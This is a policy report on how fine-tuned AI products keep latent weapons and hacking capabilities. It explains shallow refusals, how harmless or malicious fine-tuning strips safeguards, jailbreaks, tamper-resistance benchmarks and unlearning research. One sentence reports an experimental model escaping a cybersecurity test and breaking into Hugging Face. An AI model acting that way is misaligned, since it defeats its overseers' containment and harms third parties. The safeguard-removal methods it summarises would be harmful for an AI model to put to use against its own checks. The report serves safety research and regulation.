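# Governing latent dangerous capabilities in AI products fine-tuned for benign use

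## What is a latent dangerous capability?

A latent capability is an ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) product does not normally show but that further training or clever prompting can bring out. It is dangerous if it could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or break into computer systems. Companies usually build an AI product by taking a general model, which a developer has trained on a broad range of internet material, and adapting it to one job, such as teaching algebra or suggesting dinner. This changes what the product usually does, but it may leave much of the general model's ability intact. A regulator then has to decide whether to treat a product such as a cooking assistant according to its intended use or as the general model it was built from.

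### How a general model becomes a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a product in stages. In the first large stage, pre-training, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. The network consists of layers of simple processing nodes, and the strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand. All of the model's abilities depend on the same weights, so there is no separate file for chemistry that an engineer could delete, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model.

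Pre-training produces a base model, a general model that others build products on. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, so many products share a small number of base models.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A company might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images, or ask people to rate its answers and then reward the kind they preferred. Developers use the same methods for safety, by rewarding the model when it declines to help with a weapon. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with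 a stronger model.

The developer then combines the model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that puts a chat window, web access and content checks around several models, such as GPT-5. Often a different firm does this later work. A downstream developer is a company or person that modifies someone else's model or builds a product on it. Downstream developers had no say in what went into the training data, and the developer of the base model may know little about the thousands of uses that others find for it.

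### Which abilities worry regulators

*Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), considered two dangers from models with public weights, and governments still concentrate on these. A model might make it easier for non-experts to design, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or it might automate the search for software flaws and the attacks that exploit them.

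Both dangers depend on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse, describes a method that needs fewer resources, used by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. The organisation's testers take a harmful request, gather what a competent person could find by web search in a comparable time, and grade the difference between that and the model's answer. A confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

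In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that no existing model helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what the internet already offered. But Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026) notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed US agencies to build a classified process for measuring the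 advanced cyber abilities of AI models.

How much harm would follow is less certain. Someone making a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and NTIA pointed out that information may not be the hardest part. Bengio and colleagues still find it hard to say how much those material barriers hold people back. The barrier to hacking is lower because the attack itself is software.

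Neither ability is easy to separate from useful work. A model that can reason like a trained chemist will also understand explosives, and one that can find a flaw in a program can help repair or exploit it. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes a case from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff turned to a Chinese model they could download.

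### Absent, hidden and blocked abilities

A product may give no dangerous help for any of three reasons, which look the same to an ordinary user.

The ability may be absent because the model never learned it. A small model may be too weak, or a developer may have tried to keep the ability out by filtering the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, and a case involving OpenAI's gpt-oss in which it did not work. It is still unclear whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills while keeping defensive ones. The absence may also be temporary. A model may fetch missing knowledge with a search tool, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and someone with the weights can teach it new material. The Johns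 Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted by NTIA, reports that less than a month after the release of Evo, a biology model, users had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

A hidden ability is present in the weights, but training has made the model unlikely to display it, usually by teaching it to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports the view that safety fine-tuning often works as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. On this view, refusal is a habit that a change in the training or in the wording of a request can disrupt. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, sometimes just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

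An ability is blocked when the model would use it but something outside the model intervenes. The most common method is a classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and stops those it classifies as dangerous. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is a clear example. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, or most requests about biology and chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, according to Anthropic's technical documentation, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits.

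Safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers, and access rules such as a list of approved customers. Developers usually combine them, so a single ability can be both hidden and blocked. In this report, an ability is latent if it is hidden or blocked, but not if it is absent. The distinction is less clear when a modest amount of new training would supply what is missing.

To find out which case applies, testers use elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Prompting alone gives only a lower bound, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), because a model may fail when an ability is suppressed rather than absent. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not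 fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On those prompts, they could measure the safeguards or Opus 4.8, but not Fable 5's own ability.

### Three example products

How much a latent ability matters depends on who can access the model's weights and who can still intervene after the product is sold. Three products, A, B and C, illustrate the range of cases.

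Product A is a hosted general assistant with safeguards, such as Fable 5. Hosted means the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers use the model over a network. Every request to Fable 5 passes through systems that Anthropic controls, so the company can adjust a classifier, keep 30 days of traffic to look for misuse, or switch the model off. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US export order in June 2026, and later restored it.

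Product B is a narrow app, such as a cooking or tutoring assistant, whose maker rents a hosted model. The maker writes standing instructions for the model, may add its own filters, and sends each user's question to the provider. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

A talking teddy bear shows how the arrangement can go wrong. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI toy from the Singapore company FoloToy, explained how to find and light matches and talked at length about sexual matters when researchers prompted it. OpenAI, whose model powered the bear, told NPR that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy took the toy off the market but resumed sales later that month, and Futurism found that the models customers could choose for it included two newer ones from OpenAI.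 The episode did not involve weapons, but a children's toy gave the public access to abilities that had no place in a toy, and either company could have stopped it.

Product C is the same cooking or tutoring app built on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The maker ships a copy of the model on the device, so the app can work without sending a family's questions to a server. The maker can also fit its safeguards to the app's purpose. NTIA gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose developer adds filters for harmful mental-health content that a general provider might not have thought of. Open-weight models are widely used. Hall cites a count by Mozilla in which seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

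The safeguards on product C are much weaker against a determined user. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write that anyone who controls the model can trivially disable an outside filter and can fine-tune away a trained refusal. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes malicious fine-tuning in any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Product C is also harder to withdraw. When outside testers found that a 2025 update had made OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

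| Product | Who holds the weights | Who can change the safeguards | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hosted general assistant | The provider | The provider | The provider, for all users at once |
| B: narrow app on a rented hosted model | The provider | The provider, for the model and its classifiers; the app's maker, for its own filters and instructions | The maker can close the app; the provider can cut off the model |
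| C: the same app on an open-weight model, on a device | The maker, and anyone who downloads the model | The maker before sale; afterwards, anyone who controls a copy | The maker can stop selling the app, but nobody can recall every copy of the model |

### The problem for regulators

If a government regulates AI products by their purpose, a tutoring app counts as an educational tool and a cooking app as a household one. Both escape the rules on dangerous AI, and their hidden abilities are never assessed. This is a serious gap for product C, because a specialist may be able to use the weights on the device for hacking.

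A rule based on the hidden ability closes that gap, but it covers every app built on a model that could help with an attack once someone has removed the safeguards, however narrow the app's job or careful its maker. A 2023 US definition of "dual-use foundation model" took roughly this approach, including models even if safeguards kept users from their dangerous abilities. Such a rule could make the small tutoring company behind product B responsible for abilities it can neither test properly nor remove. It might achieve little in the case of product C, since an attacker can download the base model directly and doesn't need the cooking app.

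The software around a model complicates both approaches. Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on that whole system. The same weights can do more harm in an agent that runs code and opens files than in an app that only returns recipes. Testing the bare model may therefore overstate the danger of the recipe app, while testing only the app as sold may miss what the app's owner could do with the weights.

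A model with a restricted ability can still be used mostly for ordinary work, as Fable 5 is. According to Anthropic's early figures, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions did not switch to the weaker model, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. Restricting the underlying model because of its abilities would affect all of that work, as well as the small share of requests that set off the classifiers.

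## Why does benign fine-tuning leave dangerous capabilities in place?

Fine-tuning a general model on recipes teaches it to talk about food but not to forget chemistry, because the training algorithm scores only the model's answers about food. The training may, however, weaken the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A company can therefore unintentionally sell a cooking assistant that has most of the base model's hidden abilities and weaker safeguards.

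### What the training optimises

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the answers in a set of examples. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the standard objective as:

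$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and D for the set of examples, each of which pairs a question x with a good answer y. The term π is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the good answer, given the question and the earlier part of the answer. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the examples as small as possible.

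Suppose D holds 5,000 questions and answers about cooking. Every term in the sum then concerns a token in an answer about cooking. A change to the weights that erased what the model knows about nerve agents but left its cooking advice the same would not affect the loss, so the algorithm has no tendency to make that change. It also starts from the general model's weights and takes small steps. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) puts the usual step size at between a tenth and a thousandth of the average in pre-training. Most capabilities that the examples don't involve therefore stay roughly as they were.

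Fine-tuning can still accidentally damage unrelated knowledge, because all of a model's abilities share the same weights. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. When training could change every weight, the score fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources and trains only a small set of added weights, the model still scored 65% after 5,000 examples.

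This kind of damage, known as catastrophic forgetting, does not work as a safeguard. It erases useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge, and a developer who noticed it would switch to gentler training settings.

### Why refusals are shallow

Developers often train refusals with the same objective, except that the question x is now a dangerous request and the answer y is a polite refusal. The model lowers its loss by making the refusal more likely, which it can do without losing any knowledge of the subject.

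Jain and colleagues studied what fine-tuning does inside a network, using toy models whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some by compiling a small program into the weights and trained others on text generated from a fixed grammar. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using examples where the two counts always differed by the same amount. A model can fit such examples by keeping its old ability and adding that difference to its result. Jain and colleagues call this kind of addition a "wrapper".

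The wrappers were often confined to a few weights or neurons, and removing those restored the original ability. A few steps of further training also restored it, and a simple statistical probe could recover the old answer from inside the network even while the model was giving the new one. The researchers found similar results in small language models trained on simple children's stories. A model that counts letters is very different from one that can plan a cyberattack, so the experiments show how an ability can survive fine-tuning but not how refusals work in a commercial product.

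Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an earlier Meta model that people actually used, and it began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. The same opening cut the share from 85% to 1% for the base version of Google's Gemma. A model that has only learned to open with an apology can therefore look about as safe as one with full safety training.

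To see whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared the base and safety-trained models token by token on the same harmful answers. The two models gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens but similar ones to the rest. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data, where people who write sample refusals refuse at once rather than partway through a harmful answer. When developers instead reward the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it is never penalised for what it would write there. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also points to the tendency of a model writing token by token to stay consistent with what it has already written.

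Later research suggests that a model's recognition of harm goes deeper than its refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of this recognition persist, and even become clearer, far into a harmful answer. Guo and colleagues similarly found that after harmless fine-tuning, the internal signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the lost preference for refusal.

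The method used to train refusals also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse in three ways: by imitating sample refusals, by imitating refusals with written reasoning, and by comparing good answers with bad ones. Training on reasoning spread refusal more evenly through the network in two of the three models. Training on comparisons usually gave the lowest rates of harmful answers. On one set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, the Llama model trained on comparisons gave harmful answers 1% of the time, against 34% for the one trained by imitation alone, but it also refused about a third of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. No method produced refusals that were spread widely through the network and easy to correct, with little loss of general ability.

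*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that the evidence for shallow refusals comes from selected models and does not prove that safety training changes only style. This caution is reasonable for the largest models, whose internals few outsiders can examine. Still, researchers continue to treat shallow refusals as the norm. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, describes shallowness as a known property of current models and builds a defence around it. For a regulator, the depth of refusals matters less than whether the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and even refusals spread across the whole network would not show that the knowledge was gone.

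### How harmless data weakens safeguards

If a small change to the weights can create a refusal, a small change can also undo it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which has the same first author as the 2024 study, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. The researchers fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They made one pass through the data, using the officially recommended settings for Llama. Then they gave each model harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

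Every combination of model and dataset became less safe after fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama-2's rate rose from near zero to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Training Llama-2 to discuss pictures raised its rate from zero to 18.8%. Malware was among the categories in which safety weakened most consistently.

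In 2026, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models, with far fewer examples and more aggressive settings. The table shows their Alpaca results next to the earlier ones.

| Study | Model | Harmless training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% | 31.8% |
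| *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, one pass | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% |
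| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 7.3% | 9.1% |

The fine-tuning method matters a great deal. With LoRA, 100 examples did no harm, and Qwen held up fairly well even after 5,000. The 2023 researchers had already found that larger steps and smaller batches of examples did more damage, which may explain part of the jump between the two studies. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 movie-review snippets labelled as positive or negative. Afterwards, only 1.6% of its answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. Accidental weakening is a real risk, but a careful maker with a narrow task may see little of it.

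Harmless datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly can weaken a model's refusals because they consist of requests that the model should fulfil, so nearly every example trains it to comply and none trains it to refuse. *DataShield* (2026) reports that this kind of training makes the model more likely to answer requests in general without impairing its ability to recognize harm. The examples responsible contain nothing toxic, so ordinary content filters miss them. Format may also play a part. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work that found the most damage from examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation. This matters for makers of cooking and tutoring apps, whose training data would be full of ingredient lists and equations.

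Choosing fine-tuning examples carefully only partly protects a model's safety training. Some researchers had blamed the damage on a minority of examples that push the weights directly against that training. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that did this least, and it still gave harmful answers 53% of the time, compared with 76% after fine-tuning on a random 100.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation for why avoiding the sensitive weights at the start doesn't work. Picture the weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions. Refusal depends on a few directions in that space, and training on algebra initially moves the point in other directions. But the slope that the training follows changes as the point moves, and this bends the path towards the sensitive directions. The sideways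 drift behaves like the motion of an object under steady acceleration, so it grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ measures the bending. The damage to safety grows with the square of the drift, multiplied by the sensitivity λ:

$$\text{damage} \;\gtrsim\; \lambda\,(\gamma t^2)^2 = \lambda\gamma^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum damage by sixteen. The result holds only early in training and only if the model meets several geometric conditions. Springer and colleagues conclude that fragility is built into this way of training, and that restricted methods such as LoRA fail for the same reason. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA clearly delayed the damage and, for Qwen, largely prevented it over the range they tested, which supports a weaker conclusion.

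Restoring refusals also takes little training. Guo and colleagues broke the models' refusals with 100 harmless examples, then brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero with 10 examples of refusals. Zhang and colleagues repaired deliberately corrupted models with about 100 safety examples and changes to two layers, and kept almost all of the accuracy on the customer's task. Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data worked less well in the 2023 study, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was still 22.1% after training on Alpaca with 1,000 safety examples added. Repairs of this kind restore a habit of refusing without changing the model's underlying knowledge.

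The judges in these studies assessed whether the model complied, and a small model may comply but give wrong answers, so a high rate of harmful answers does not mean a high level of uplift. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) therefore counts an attack on a model's safeguards as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a harder version of MMLU. The most dramatic result in the table would not meet a similar standard, because Llama lost about a fifth of its MMLU score along with its refusals. Qwen lost only 6%, so it is better evidence that a model can lose its safeguards and keep its abilities.

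Guo and colleagues tested two models, both from 2024 and much smaller than the leading models. It is an open question how far harmless fine-tuning weakens the refusals of a 2026 frontier model.

An app's maker sees nothing wrong, because the fine-tuned assistant gives better recipes and a test of those recipes will not reveal that it has become more willing to discuss explosives. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering and note that developers often test safety only on the original model. A provider's safety results therefore may not hold for its customers' versions. The provider of a hosted model can at least keep running its classifiers around the customer's version, although Stanford HAI (2024) warned that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. In an app that runs an open-weight model on the device, the trained refusals may be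 the only safeguard.

### Can a developer keep an ability out?

To remove an ability rather than just hide it, a developer has to train the model specifically to lose it or prevent the model from ever learning it. Researchers have tried unlearning after training, filtering the training data, and suppressing the knowledge during pre-training.

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a model's knowledge of a particular subject. One common method, RMU, scrambles the network's internal activity when it processes text on that subject and tries to preserve its activity on everything else. Circuit breaking works similarly. These methods change the objective, but they act on a model that has already learned the subject, and the knowledge tends to return. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers had consistently undone such safeguards within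 several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. Even harmless training can restore the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their circuit-broken models on Wikipedia articles, the models quickly recovered their knowledge of dangerous biology.

The same team tested filtering by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The stronger version removed all of these, about 8% of the pre-training documents. The weaker version used a small classifier to recheck some of them, which kept more ordinary biology in the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

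The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that relates to weapons but is not itself dangerous. They first had to repair the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. On a version that hid the answer choices, the filtered models did about as well as chance, with no apparent loss of general ability. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, more than ten times what the unlearning methods withstood. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia restored none of the knowledge, as one would expect if they had never learned it.

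A model trained on filtered data can stop refusing harmful requests and still provide little dangerous biological information. This may be the most useful finding for developers of harmless apps.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could go further by training against the unwanted subject during the model's initial training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. First they removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents that adjusted the weights to increase the model's loss on medical text.

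To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each finished model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on everything. These are the results for their largest models, of about 1 billion parameters:

| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
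| Filtering out individual medical words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering plus suppression during pre-training | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

The advantage grew with model size. Suppression multiplied the required training by 3 in a model with 113 million parameters, by 4 at 224 million and by 14 at 521 million. The models lost little general ability, though they got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

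In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data. A few hundred scientific papers would supply that much text. Every method in the comparison eventually failed.

The filtering results of the two studies seem to conflict, since filtered models withstood 300 million tokens in one and caught up after 100,000 in the other. The main reason is probably that the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer expert questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it could predict the next token of a medical paper. A model can get better at prediction by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which takes much less text than learning virology. The models also differed in size and training, so the figure of 20 times is best read as a comparison between methods within one experiment,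 not as an estimate of how long a dangerous ability would stay out of a commercial model.

Both teams worked with small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the largest. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model scored 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, so filtering had limited expertise to keep out. A much larger model might work out some missing facts from the rest of its scientific knowledge. Outside testing also matters, because developers of tamper-resistant models have often reported resistance to thousands of training steps where independent testers then found resistance to only several hundred, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues.

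The findings are also limited because neither experiment tested hacking. A filter can find documents that contain facts about medicine or virology, but hacking depends more on general programming skill.

A user may also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. The researchers note that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help. That argument is stronger for a small model that repeats a fact than for a powerful one that can combine many papers into a working plan.

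Filtering and suppression happen before the base model exists, so only its developer can apply them. The maker of a cooking app can choose a filtered base model if one is available. Otherwise it has only unlearning, the weakest of the three methods. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could also leave dangerous biology out of the weights and keep it in a separate database that only approved researchers can connect to the model. This relies on filtered models still being able to work with text in the prompt.

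## How easily does further training recover them?

Someone who holds a model's weights can usually remove its refusals with a short training run that leaves its other abilities largely intact. Making the model better at biology or hacking takes more work, and published attempts have had mixed results. People often describe both as recovering a dangerous capability, but testers check for lost refusals by counting how often the model complies with harmful requests, and for increased skill by scoring a compliant model's work on a hard task.

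### Removing refusals

In February 2026 Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench, a standard set of attacks and tests for models whose weights the attacker controls. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Two used harmless training data, as a careless app maker might, and six used harmful data. The ninth altered the model's internal activity as it ran, without changing its weights. For each model and method, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general exam. A grading model scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complied with the harmful request and how specific and convincing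 it was.

At least one method worked on every model, with the worst score above 0.74 in all 21 cases and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The most damaging method, which builds a jailbreak into the training examples, averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it could change every weight and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method. Harmless data did less damage. For the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training.

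Larger models did no better in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

The defences mostly failed. One called TAR, which simulates attacks during safety training so that the model learns to withstand them, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general exam, against 45% for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves, to three models. Two cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to below 10%, and malicious training still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that simple, well-known methods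 could bypass two published defences against harmful fine-tuning without any fine-tuning.

These scores partly reflect how well a model writes, and they do not measure uplift. Among the Llama models, the instruction-trained versions ended up with higher scores than the base versions although both refused about equally often, apparently because the instruction-trained versions wrote better answers. TamperBench also covers only defences that rely on refusal, so it does not test how well filtering the training data withstands tampering.

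Once someone has removed the refusals from an open-weight model and published the result, other users can download it instead of repeating the work. "Uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public.

A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model has less freedom, because the provider can limit the length of training, inspect the data and keep its classifiers running. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples, which gives some idea of what such limits might achieve. A defence called Booster, tuned for this attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the base version of Llama-3-8B still scored 0.41. Inspecting the data is also imperfect, since earlier researchers had disguised harmful training data so that it passed a provider's checks.

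### Raising the underlying skill

OpenAI tried to measure the second kind of change before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a near-final version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, in which the training algorithm rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks.

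They first removed the refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its score on a test of graduate-level science did not drop. They then trained separate versions to be more skilled in each field.

For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser while answering specialist questions, some from public collections and some from the company's own experts. In early trials, the model was weakest at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team built extra training material for that skill. The team then ran four tests, covering practical know-how, errors in published procedures, the stages of making a biological threat, and troubleshooting. For the troubleshooting test, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online.

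For cybersecurity, the team gave the model a command line, standard security tools and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps.

The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

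Training raised biology scores substantially, but much of the gain came from removing refusals. On the questions about making a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts' 20%. The retrained version remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even with the extra material. It beat o3 by one point on the test of practical know-how and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, usually by a small margin. In four further tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

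In cybersecurity, the training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

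The researchers attributed the difference mainly to refusals and web browsing, which accounted for most of the gain in biology. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. It rarely used the browser for them, and the browser helped in only 4% of cases. It failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as mismanaging its time and abandoning good approaches too early, and it had already been trained extensively in that kind of work. A training run can therefore greatly raise a model's score on a test of dangerous ability while adding little skill.

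OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for releasing the model. First, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even fine-tuning with OpenAI's own tools did not bring the model to the High level in either field. Second, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little to what an attacker could download.

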